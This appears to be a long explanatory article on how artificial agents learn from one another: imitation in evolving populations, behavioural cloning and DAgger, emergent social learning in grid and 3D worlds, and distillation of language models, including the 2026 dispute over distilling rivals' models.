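Curran and O'Riordan doubted that teaching could achieve as much without genetic evolution. They argued that a pupil that imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it, so at best every agent would come to resemble the teacher. In the mushroom world, however, noise and selection allowed the population to surpass its first teachers without genetic inheritance. Its networks had no inner layers and only a simple task to learn, so the doubt may still be justified for harder tasks.

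### Behaviours that evolution alone did not reach

Genetic evolution can get stuck when a better behaviour requires several changes at once and each change is useless or harmful on its own. *Discovering and Maintaining Behaviours Inaccessible to Incremental Genetic Evolution* (Borg, Channon and Day, 2011) tested whether imitation could help in such a case.

Their agents had to reach a reward on a 20-by-20 grid, on five maps of increasing difficulty. The first map had no river. On each later map the river was one cell wider, and the number of stones for building a bridge fell from 20 on the first map to none on the last. An agent that entered uncovered water died. On the last map, an agent could succeed only by finding two rare objects and putting both on the same water cell, where they counted as a raft, and it earned nothing for carrying just one of them to the river.

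When the simulation built a newborn's network from its genes, it replaced two of the 308 weights with random numbers but left the genes unchanged. An agent could therefore behave in a way that its genes did not encode, but its children could not inherit that behaviour genetically. In the imitating populations, a newborn followed one of its parents through the maps, and backpropagation brought its outputs closer to the parent's. A random change that happened to help the parent could thus influence the child's network.

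Borg and his co-authors compared these populations with two kinds that did not imitate. One had the same random errors, and the other had a higher rate of genetic mutation instead. They ran 15 populations of each kind for up to five million contests between agents. All the populations solved the first two maps, and these shares of them solved the rest:

| Map | Errors, no imitation | Extra mutation, no imitation | Errors and imitation |
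|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| 4 | 93% | 87% | 33% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Five of the 15 imitating populations solved the last map, while none of the 30 others did. This is good evidence that imitation helped, although it doesn't prove that genetic evolution could never find the raft. Random errors were not enough by themselves, since the populations with errors but no imitation never succeeded.

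Populations that imitated were less reliable on the third and fourth maps than those that didn't. The raft worked on any river, so a population that discovered it could cross the rivers on both the fourth and fifth maps without building a bridge. The ten imitating populations that never solved the last map did not get past the fourth either, though most populations without imitation did so by building bridges. Imitation can pass on harmful errors as well as useful ones, which may have made it harder to keep the precise behaviour needed to build bridges.

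### Learning from elders and from peers

All the teachers so far, apart from those of Cox and Adams, belonged to an earlier generation than their learners. Acerbi and Parisi also tried a version in which mushroom agents learned only from the five agents of their own generation that currently had the most energy. Useful behaviour never developed. All the newborns started with random weights, so the best were hardly better than the rest, and whatever a generation learned disappeared with it.

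Learning from peers helped when agents also learned from elders. Acerbi and Parisi removed the noise from the lessons again and varied the chance that an agent would learn from peers instead of elders. A 10% chance made almost no difference, but higher chances let the population improve beyond the ceiling it had reached with elders alone. The best results came at 60%, and even at 90% performance was fairly good, because the few lessons from elders were enough to preserve what earlier generations had learned.

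Acerbi and Parisi attribute this to the random weights each agent is born with. Some newborns happen to have a useful behaviour that the elders lack, and agents that learn from the most successful peers can pick it up. Acerbi and Parisi argue that this search is better directed than adding random noise to the teachers' outputs, because it spreads only variants that have earned energy. They did not measure how much of the benefit came from selecting successful variants and how much came from extra variation of any kind.

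Learning from peers helped most when the environment changed. In another simulation, with the usual noise, the agents had 100 generations to learn which mushrooms to eat. At generation 101, the edible mushrooms became poisonous and the poisonous ones edible. Performance collapsed, and a population that learned only from elders recovered very slowly. A population whose agents had a 30% chance of learning from peers recovered much faster.

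An agent that has learned the old behaviour well now heads for poison, while one with random weights eats some of each kind. A poorly taught agent can therefore do better than a well-taught one. Lessons from the peers with the most energy help replace the old behaviour.

Acerbi and Parisi then let the preference for peers evolve. Each agent had a gene that set its chance of learning from peers, and the 20 best agents of each generation each passed it on to five offspring. The average chance fell during the first 100 generations, when elders were the better teachers, and rose quickly after the change. Acerbi and Parisi tested only one sudden, complete reversal. They predicted that peers would become more useful as the world changed faster, but left gradual change for later work.

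In *Cultural Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, Curran and O'Riordan (2007) subjected populations with both genes and teachers to a similar shock. After 200 generations, agents that had been learning to win at tic-tac-toe or connect-four had to lose instead. In a third task, agents had been learning to tell whether a string of five digits contained an odd number of 1s, and the correct answers were reversed. All the teaching came from the previous generation.

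The taught population's score fell much further than the evolution-only population's in the third task, and slightly further in connect-four. The first newborns after the change had learned from teachers chosen for their success under the old rules. Curran and O'Riordan suggested teaching between peers as a remedy, which Acerbi and Parisi had tested the year before.

Despite falling further, the taught populations recovered faster in both of these tasks. Curran and O'Riordan attribute this to the populations' greater variety. Because teaching made up for mediocre genes, selection had removed fewer of them, and some of the surviving networks were better suited to the new rules. But in tic-tac-toe the taught population was also more varied, and it never regained its lead after the change.

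## Can agents learn to imitate without being programmed to?

The learners in the previous section copied because a training rule moved their outputs towards a teacher's. An agent that learns only from its own rewards can also learn to copy others if copying earns it more reward. Researchers have produced this kind of imitation in navigation tasks, but only under certain conditions, and so far it has not carried over to a more open-ended world. This section starts with programmed imitation because its weaknesses are part of the reason for seeking an alternative.

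### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to program imitation is behavioural cloning. Engineers record an expert, which may be a person or another program, and train a network to predict what the expert did in each situation. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

−log π(a | s)

over the recorded examples, where s is a situation, a is the expert's action in it, and π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to that action. An example in which the learner gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one in which it gives 0.1 contributes 2.30. As in the mushroom lessons, the learner never finds out whether the expert's action was a good one.

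The examples all come from situations the expert got into. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings don't show what to do near the kerb. If the learner makes a small steering mistake and drifts towards the kerb, it is in a situation it never trained on. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much worse than the expert an imitator can do. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and the penalty for any single step is at most 1, then over T steps the learner's total penalty is at most the expert's plus T²ε. The limit grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first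 mistake and more steps that can go wrong afterwards. For example, a learner that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps and always recovers at once averages 0.01 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 0.1 in a task of 1,000. If its first mistake instead makes every later step wrong, it averages about 0.5 wrong steps in the shorter task and 48 in the longer one.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts, and the expert then labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains on these examples together with the original recordings, and the cycle repeats. The learner now gets examples of how to steer away from the kerb. The total extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing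 game and at playing Super Mario Bros., but the expert has to be available throughout training.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method can avoid the T² growth, even if the learner can question the expert. However, Foster, Block and Misra show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the usual case is better. If the learner trains on the logarithmic objective above and uses a single network for every step, the number of demonstrations it needs to copy a consistent expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their imitators fell no further behind the expert as the task got longer, once rewards were put on a common scale. They still expect cloning to be unstable in some practical uses, as others have often observed.

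Cloning isn't meant to produce a learner better than its expert, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). To surpass the expert, a learner needs another signal, such as a reward of its own.

### Learning from what a mentor's actions achieve

Behavioural cloning also requires a record of the expert's actions, which an observer often can't see. A robot can see where another robot goes but not the motor commands that move it. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, designed a learner that sees only how a mentor's situation changes from one step to the next. In the terms of the first section, this is closer to emulation than to imitation.

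The learner estimates V(s), the total future reward it can expect from situation s, as

V(s) = R(s) + γ × max { maxₐ Σₜ P(t | s, a) V(t), Σₜ Pₘ(t | s) V(t) }.

R(s) is the reward in situation s, which the learner knows in advance, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The first term in the braces is the value of the learner's own best action, where P(t | s, a) is its estimate of the chance that action a leads to situation t. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses only this term. The second term is the value of doing whatever the mentor does in s, where Pₘ(t | s) is the learner's estimate of the chance that the mentor moves from s to t.

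Suppose the learner is at a junction in a maze and none of its own moves has led anywhere useful. It has seen the mentor go from the junction to a corridor worth 0.8 in nine cases out of ten, and to a dead end worth 0 in the rest. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and no reward at the junction itself, the learner values the junction at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65, although it has never been in the corridor. It still has to find out which of its actions leads there, so it tries the one whose results so far look most like the mentor's, and occasionally a random one.

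In a maze on a 25-by-25 grid, where the best route took 133 steps, a learner with a mentor could reach the goal reliably after about 20,000 steps of experience, while one without a mentor needed about 200,000. These figures don't include the mentor's own training.

A learner could also learn from a mentor with a different goal. In another maze, a mentor on its way somewhere else used a dangerous shortcut that novices almost never survived. The learner first found a long, safe route to its own goal, then switched to the shortcut and reached its goal nearly twice as often. Learners could also combine parts of two mentors' routes.

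But a mentor can mislead a learner. In one test, the learner started with the false belief that certain moves led to places with high rewards, and the mentor never went near enough to correct it. A learner that trusted its model of the mentor without question got stuck there every time. Price and Boutilier therefore had the learner subtract a penalty for uncertainty from both its own estimate and the mentor-based one, and use the mentor-based one only if it was still higher, which let the learner escape. They added another check for mentors with different abilities, because a robot on wheels could otherwise keep returning to the foot of a staircase it had seen a robot with legs climb.

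*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to deep neural networks, with the aim of outperforming mediocre experts. In both versions, though, engineers decided in advance that the learner would use what it saw the mentor do.

### Following a teacher for the reward

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) let training determine whether an agent would imitate. Their learner shared a set of rooms with a teacher that always knew which corner contained the goal. The learner earned reward only for reaching the goal, not for following the teacher, and nothing in its network identified the teacher as another agent.

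When the learner could see the whole layout and the goal, having a teacher made no difference to its performance. When the researchers hid the goal, a learner on its own could do no better than check the possible corners one by one. A learner that shared the rooms with a teacher learned to use the teacher's movements and found the goal in fewer steps.

Restricting the learner's view to its immediate surroundings had a similar effect. In a single room the teacher didn't help, but with more rooms the learner learned to seek out the teacher and follow it to the goal. It could then do the same in a layout of nine rooms without further training.

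However, the learner did not know its way around. Without the teacher, it went to a goal only if it could already see one. Otherwise, it waited in the starting room for the teacher to appear. Borsa and her co-authors fixed this by hiding the teacher with a probability that rose in stages from 25% to 100%, after which the learner could find goals on its own.

These learners needed no theory of what the teacher knew or wanted. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) also studies learning without such a theory. Its simulated agents watch an expert search for rewards and then have to search without the expert. The paper examines whether the simple social cues they rely on are enough for them to acquire knowledge of the environment that also helps in new conditions.

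### Goal Cycle: when reward is not enough

The teacher in those rooms knew something the learner could not see. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) instead used experts that had more skill but no hidden information, and found that ordinary reinforcement learners failed to benefit from them.

They explain why with a task in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and earns reward only at the goal. A novice sees an expert open the door, which would be very useful to know about. But a common form of reinforcement learning changes the weights in proportion to

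Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Rₜ is the reward that the novice itself goes on to earn after step t, and the rest is the direction in weight space that makes its action at that step more likely. If the novice earns nothing in that episode, every term is zero, and its weights are the same as if the expert had not been there.

Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict its next observation from the current one and its own action. The training error was the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual images. An opening door is hard to predict the first time, so it produces an error and the network learns from it even without reward. To predict well, the network also has to anticipate what other agents will do. It does not have to copy them, and it can stop following an agent if doing so earns little reward.

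They tested this in Goal Cycle, a 13-by-13 grid with three identical goal tiles at random positions. Each episode had a hidden order in which to visit the tiles repeatedly. An agent earned 1 for the first tile it reached and 1 for each later tile in the right order, and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. After the first tile, a random choice between the other two loses 0.25 on average, so an agent that hasn't learned to use what a guess reveals does best to stop. The novice usually shared the grid with two experts, whose colour changed from red to blue as they earned rewards and back to red when they made a mistake, so the novice could see who was doing well.

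Agents that trained alone all stopped after one tile, even with the prediction task. So did agents that trained among experts without it. With both the experts and the prediction task, most of the five agents ended up scoring higher than the experts, while others failed to learn. (A caption in the paper credits this result instead to a simpler task, reconstructing the current observation.)

The successful novices outscored the experts by waiting while an expert found the right order and incurred the penalties, then following that expert. This is free-riding of the kind in Rogers's model, so the higher scores don't mean that the novices knew more than the experts.

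The penalty for stepping on a wrong tile also mattered. Without it, agents learned to find the order themselves instead of relying on the experts. Laland's rule that animals copy when learning alone is difficult or risky seems to apply here, although nobody programmed the agents to follow it.

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the trained agents, without further training, to three new worlds, each with its own experts. One was Goal Cycle with four tiles, which has six possible orders instead of two. The others were a set of four rooms and a maze, each with a single goal hidden behind walls. The agents that had learned to follow experts did much better than those that had trained alone. Agents trained by behavioural cloning did worse than the original three-tile experts in all three worlds. With four tiles, the three-tile experts kept visiting tiles in the wrong order and ended with large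 negative scores. The social learners could watch the new experts and adapt.

As in Borsa's rooms, agents that learned to follow experts successfully came to depend on them. Ndousse and colleagues followed one agent that could at first solve the three-tile task alone but lost this ability as it came to rely on experts. When they instead trained it alone in 75% of episodes, it could both learn from experts and solve the task alone, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

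### Remembering after the expert has left

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) set out to train an agent that would watch an expert, remember the route and repeat it alone. Repeating it alone matters because an agent may follow an expert to every tile on the route without learning their order. A journal published the work the following year as *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*. The agent's weights stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns from an expert goes into the network's short-term memory, much as a language model can use a door code in its context.

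Their world, GoalCycle3D, has hills, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres that serve as goals. Each task has one correct cycle for visiting the goals, which earns the same reward in either direction. With five goals, an agent that picks an order at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The expert was a scripted program with access to the correct cycle.

To measure learning from the expert, they tested each agent in three conditions and calculated

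CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's score. A_full, A_solo and A_half are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, never, and only for the first half. Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20, 0 and 10 in the three conditions, so its CT is 0.75. If it also remembers, it scores 20, 0 and 20, and its CT is 1. An agent that can do the task alone scores 20 in all three, so its CT is 0. Intermediate values are harder to interpret, because an agent that follows imperfectly and remembers a little can have the same CT as one that only follows.

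In a small, flat world, training went through four phases. The agent first explored without much success. It then learned to follow, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember, and CT approached 1. Finally, it learned to find the right cycle by experiment, and CT fell back towards 0 while its score continued to rise. Here, copying was a step towards learning alone, as Bhoopchand and colleagues never saw agents develop this skill at experimenting without first learning socially.

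To keep the agent in the third phase, they used a method called automatic domain randomisation. It made the tasks more varied and difficult when CT was high and easier when CT was low, so that the agent always had a reason to watch the expert. Two other ingredients also need explaining. Expert dropout hid the expert for parts of an episode. The attention loss was an extra task of predicting where the expert was relative to the agent, a narrower version of Ndousse's prediction task. The researchers then removed the ingredients and trained ten agents for each version:

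| What they removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Expert | Agents failed to solve even part of the task |
| Memory | The same |
| Attention loss | The same |
| Expert dropout | Agents learned faster but could not carry on after the expert left |
| Automatic adjustment of difficulty | Agents did well on only some tasks |
| All variation in the tasks | Agents hardly learned |

The first four comparisons were in empty worlds and the last two were in worlds with obstacles. All six used five goals.

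The full agent kept repeating the route for several stretches of 900 steps after the expert had gone, even though its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps in total. It also learned from recordings of a human, but of only one player, who was a member of the team. On new tasks in an empty world with four goals, its CT reached 0.85. It did less well with more goals and in larger worlds, where a full demonstration takes longer and there is more to remember.

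The researchers tested whether the agent was copying the expert or just being prompted to act by the expert's presence. Each cycle could be completed in either of two directions, and over 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. This is strong evidence that the agent got the information from the expert.

The agent copied mistakes just as faithfully. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating the route after the expert had left, even though it lost points by doing so. It had trained only with nearly perfect experts, so it had no chance to learn when not to copy one. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a mixture of good and bad experts, so that agents learn which experts to copy.

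### A world where it did not work

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried this approach in a much richer world. Their environment, Multi-Agent Craftax, resembles the game Minecraft. Agents gather wood and stone, make tools, fight monsters and try to stay alive, and they earn reward for each of 22 achievements. Many achievements depend on others. For example, an agent needs a crafting table nearby to make a pickaxe.

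New agents trained beside experts that averaged 15.84 achievements per episode. They averaged as follows:

| Expert's presence in training | Without prediction task | With prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Never visible | 15.44 | not tested |
| Visible throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Visible for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |

Putting these figures into the formula for CT gives −0.056 without the prediction task and −0.010 with it. Both have a margin of error of about 0.08, so neither is clearly different from zero.

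This test could hardly have detected social learning, though, because the agents that never saw an expert were almost as good as the experts. Even an agent that matched the experts exactly would have had a CT of only 0.025, well within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues also compared agents trained separately in each of the three conditions, whereas Bhoopchand and colleagues tested one trained agent in all three. The figures from Ye and colleagues therefore measure whether an expert's presence improved training, not whether a trained agent could learn from a new expert within an episode.

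The prediction task also differed. Predicting their own surroundings made agents perform worse, so in the experiments with experts they predicted only what other players would do. These predictions seemed to work when another player was in view, but the agents tended to drift apart. A bonus for staying close kept them together but reduced their achievements, probably because they explored less and collected fewer resources.

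The agents did benefit from what others had built. In a separate experiment, four agents that all started as novices used tables built by others more than 90% of the time, and they reached some difficult achievements more often than an agent on its own. Using another agent's table, like following another agent through an open door, saves work but doesn't show that any agent learned to build a table by watching.

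The contrast with Goal Cycle suggests that emergent imitation depends heavily on the task. In all the successful experiments, agents had to find their way to places, so an agent could earn the same rewards as an expert by walking behind it, before understanding anything. Walking behind an expert that is mining coal earns nothing, so an agent would have to work out what the expert is doing and repeat it later with its own tools. Learning alone was also harder in Goal Cycle, where a wrong guess lost points, than in Craftax, where agents could pick up many rewards by themselves. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on short episodes, visible goals and a first reward that is easy to find.

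A fairer test in Craftax would need a better expert. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier agent that trained alone for a billion steps, ten times as long as their own agents, and reached about 90% of the achievements (roughly 20 of the 22). A novice that learned to match it would have a CT of about 0.22, large enough for their experiment to detect.

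## How do today's AI models learn from other models?

Developers of today's language models program imitation directly instead of letting it emerge from rewards. They do this through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised the name in 2015, but the learning rule is close to the one used to train the mushroom agents, except that the model learns to imitate words instead of movements.

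### What a teacher's probabilities add

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token it knows a probability, then picks one of the likelier ones. Suppose that a training text reads "She poured the tea into a cup", that the learner has got as far as the last word, and that there are only three candidates:

| Word | Learner's probability | Teacher's probability | Push from the text | Push from the teacher |
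|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| mug | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| shoe | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.40 | −0.38 |

When a sentence ends in "cup", ordinary training sets the target probability to 1 for "cup" and 0 for every other word, so it makes "mug" less likely along with "shoe". Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as the target instead. These reflect that "mug" would also have been a sensible ending, so distillation makes "mug" slightly more likely.

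Distillation measures the mismatch between the two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)],

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for word v and p(v) is the learner's. The divergence is 0 when the models agree completely, and 0.43 in this example. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, write out what training does to reduce it: the number behind each word's probability moves in proportion to q(v) − p(v), which is the last column of the table. The delta rule used the same gap.

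A company that uses another company's model over the internet often gets only text, without the probabilities, but it can still train its own model on that text. A teacher that completes the sentence 100 times will write "cup" about 70 times, "mug" about 28 times and "shoe" about twice, so the learner is taught the same probabilities on average but needs more examples.

### When the learner writes and the teacher scores

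Training on text that the teacher wrote is a form of behavioural cloning, so one early mistake can lead to more mistakes in the rest of the learner's answer. The learner may also copy the teacher's confident style without its accuracy, and it can pick up hidden traits of the teacher from the text. Models can lose knowledge when they are trained repeatedly on model outputs.

In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from an American AI company, credits DAgger as an inspiration. The score is

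log (teacher's probability) − log (learner's probability).

If the learner in the example writes "shoe", it scores log 0.02 − log 0.40 = −3.0, and training makes "shoe" less likely. If it writes "mug", it scores +0.34. The teacher only has to process the learner's text once, which takes much less computing than writing an answer of its own.

In one of the company's examples, a small model had to answer a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer was zero, because ice melts, but the model treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began each mistaken line of reasoning. It gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the small model had already written.

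On-policy distillation mostly selects among outputs the learner already produces occasionally. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested four models on artificial tasks. When the teacher taught a new procedure, the share of exactly correct answers rose from near zero to above 95%. When answers depended on facts the learner lacked, the share never rose much above 30%. The teacher gave the correct digits high probability, but the learner spread its guesses across digits it could not tell apart. Training on teacher-written text can introduce new material, and Thinking Machines did this before switching to on-policy distillation.

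### Copying compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may give only one score for a whole answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely in this way. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and on maths problems a program checked whether the result was right. An answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 were right and earned 1 each, the right answers would score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same score, including the good steps in a failed proof. If all 16 answers fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

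DeepSeek then tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science. Another trained on 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning at all. These are the percentages they got right:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 | R1 itself |
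|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test and came fairly close to its teacher, R1, which is about 20 times its size. But R1 had itself learned by reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares a small model that searched for solutions itself with a small model that copied what a much larger one had found. DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still take large models and more reinforcement learning.

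Someone also has to pay for the search. R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, worth $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A forerunner that learned by reinforcement learning alone used 101,000 of those hours, creating training data used 5,000, and R1 itself used 41,000. The total excludes the base model. DeepSeek put the cost of V3, another model built on the same base, at $5.6 million, which is 19 times as much.

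The results Thinking Machines reports for on-policy distillation look even better. In figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, a model that had already trained on teacher-written text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines itself used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model's score from 60% to 70%. It estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computing. The lower figure applies if the text already exists, and the higher one includes the computing the teacher would use to write it. Neither figure includes the computing needed to train the teacher.

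In a further experiment, engineers at Thinking Machines trained a model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the model it had started from. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less computing. According to the company, most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, and a learner can skip that search once another model has found one.

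With a single learner, though, distillation saves no compute overall, because the teacher has to be trained too and distillation adds another 1 or 2%. With ten learners, the total is 1.1 to 1.2 times the compute of one reinforcement-learning run, instead of ten times. Engineers don't need distillation to make ten identical models, because they can copy the weights. Distillation is useful when the learner differs from the teacher, for example because it is smaller or has skills of its own to keep. The saving may then be smaller, since the 50-to-100-fold figure comes from a learner with the same design as its teacher.

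### The strongest teacher may not be the best

In the social-learning tournament and the mushroom world, agents benefited from learning from others that were doing well. On-policy distillation complicates that rule, because the teacher has to score text it might never have written itself. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) trained fresh copies of one learner with different teachers and tested the copies on 172 programming problems. When the teacher was a copy of the learner that had already improved through reinforcement learning, the learner's average score rose from 7.10 to 13.55 out of 100. With each of two stronger models as the teacher, the average fell below 4.

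Ma explains this by how close the teacher is to the learner, measured by the average log probability that the teacher gives to the learner's own reasoning. Ma noticed the pattern only after seeing the programming results, so the follow-up in competition maths is better evidence. In that test, the learner taught by the improved copy finished 7.0 points ahead of one taught by a stronger model.

Closeness can't be all that matters, since a teacher identical to the learner would have nothing to correct. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective for a small learner, but it proposes judging a teacher by whether the scores it gives separate the learner's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than by closeness.

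A teacher model can help a learner without being able to solve the practice problems. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), teachers that had gone through additional training helped learners even when the practice set contained only problems those teachers got wrong. Teachers trained by the same recipe as the learner didn't help, even on problems they always got right. Thinking Machines trained a learner on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem, and it came close to its teacher's level. The learners that improved must have picked up a way of working, because one answer, or a set of wrong ones, could hardly explain the improvement.

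### Can a learner surpass its teacher?

A pupil can do better than the teacher it imitates, although Curran and O'Riordan doubted that it could do much better. In 2018, Furlanello and colleagues trained "born-again" networks, larger than Curran and O'Riordan's, that outperformed teachers of the same size. In 2024, Burns and colleagues presented weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learned from a weaker model's answers and outperformed it. The large model already knew a great deal, so the teacher may mainly have shown it which task to do.

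The results of 2026 are more surprising because the learner is often smaller than the teacher and starts out worse. Zhong and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a small version of Google's Gemma on household tasks described in text, such as heating an apple. The small model began with a success rate of 16.5%, against 68.9% for its much larger teacher. It reached 82.8% during training, then fell to 73.7% by the end. The same rise and fall appeared in 9 of 11 runs with different models and methods.

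They explain this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of the time. The learner starts with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10, so it succeeds about 10% of the time. If training raises the 0.10 to 0.83 before the 0.99 changes much, the learner succeeds 82% of the time. But the rule pushes every probability towards the teacher's, whether or not the learner's choice was working, so the 0.99 eventually falls to 0.83 too and the learner's success rate drops to 69%.

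The measurements fit this account. At their peak, the two learners examined most closely solved 57% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed and at least 93% of those that their teachers usually solved. After the peak, one learner's probability of taking successful actions that its teacher strongly disfavoured fell by two-thirds within five updates.

Stopping training early would keep some of the gain, but performance peaks at different times on different tasks. Zhong and colleagues instead switched off the teacher's correction wherever the learner had succeeded with a choice the teacher rated lower, and kept such choices from becoming too unlikely. The learner's final scores beat the teacher's by up to 20 points, which was possible because the learner also knew whether each attempt had succeeded. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) similarly uses success, giving more weight to a teacher's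 suggestion if the learner would do better by taking it and then finishing the task itself.

The advantage also depends on the learner's size. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a learner with 8 billion weights averaged 76.1% on six tests after a modified form of on-policy distillation, while its 30-billion-weight teacher averaged 73.8%. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same learner scored below the teacher. A 4-billion-weight learner beat the teacher on only some of the tests.

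In the experiments in *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), one attempt by a distilled model never did as well as the best of many attempts by the same model before distillation. The improvement from distillation came from problems that the model could already solve occasionally, so a learner that overtakes its teacher might only have become more reliable at things it could already do. Smaller learners stayed further below their teachers.

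That can't fully explain the results on the household tasks. In one of Zhong's episodes, the learner initially gave the necessary step of going to the microwave a probability of about 1 in 11,000, and training raised it to 87%. The learner would almost never have found that step through repeated attempts. Perhaps a task like this benefits more because a single missing step can block it, and the teacher can supply that step.

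### Distillation inside the laboratories

Most distillation causes no dispute, because companies use their own models or ones they have permission to copy. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes how common distillation has become. Google uses a large model to teach the smaller Gemma 3. DeepSeek's V4 learned from several specialists, each first trained by reinforcement learning in one field. A single model trained in one field after another tends to lose earlier skills as it learns new ones, and using specialists avoids this. The chip company Nvidia used more than ten specialists to teach its Nemotron 3 Ultra. Such specialists are usually the same size as the learner.

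A model can also be its own teacher. The coding company Cursor puts a hint in a model's context, then trains the same model to behave as it did with the hint when the hint is absent. Thinking Machines used an earlier version of a model to restore its ability to follow instructions, which later training had damaged. Training on company documents had raised the model's score on questions about them from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. After the model learned from its earlier version, its instruction-following score rose to 83% and its score on the documents rose to 41%.

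### The dispute over rivals' models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each complained in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission. According to the American law and policy publication Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies by name in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They accepted that distillation is legitimate in general, but objected to its use on restricted American models at huge scale, through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. They also called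 DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data from American models.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 first appeared in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after mid-2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Writing in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li add that the advisory gave no evidence, and cite the ministry's claim that many US companies have distilled Chinese models.

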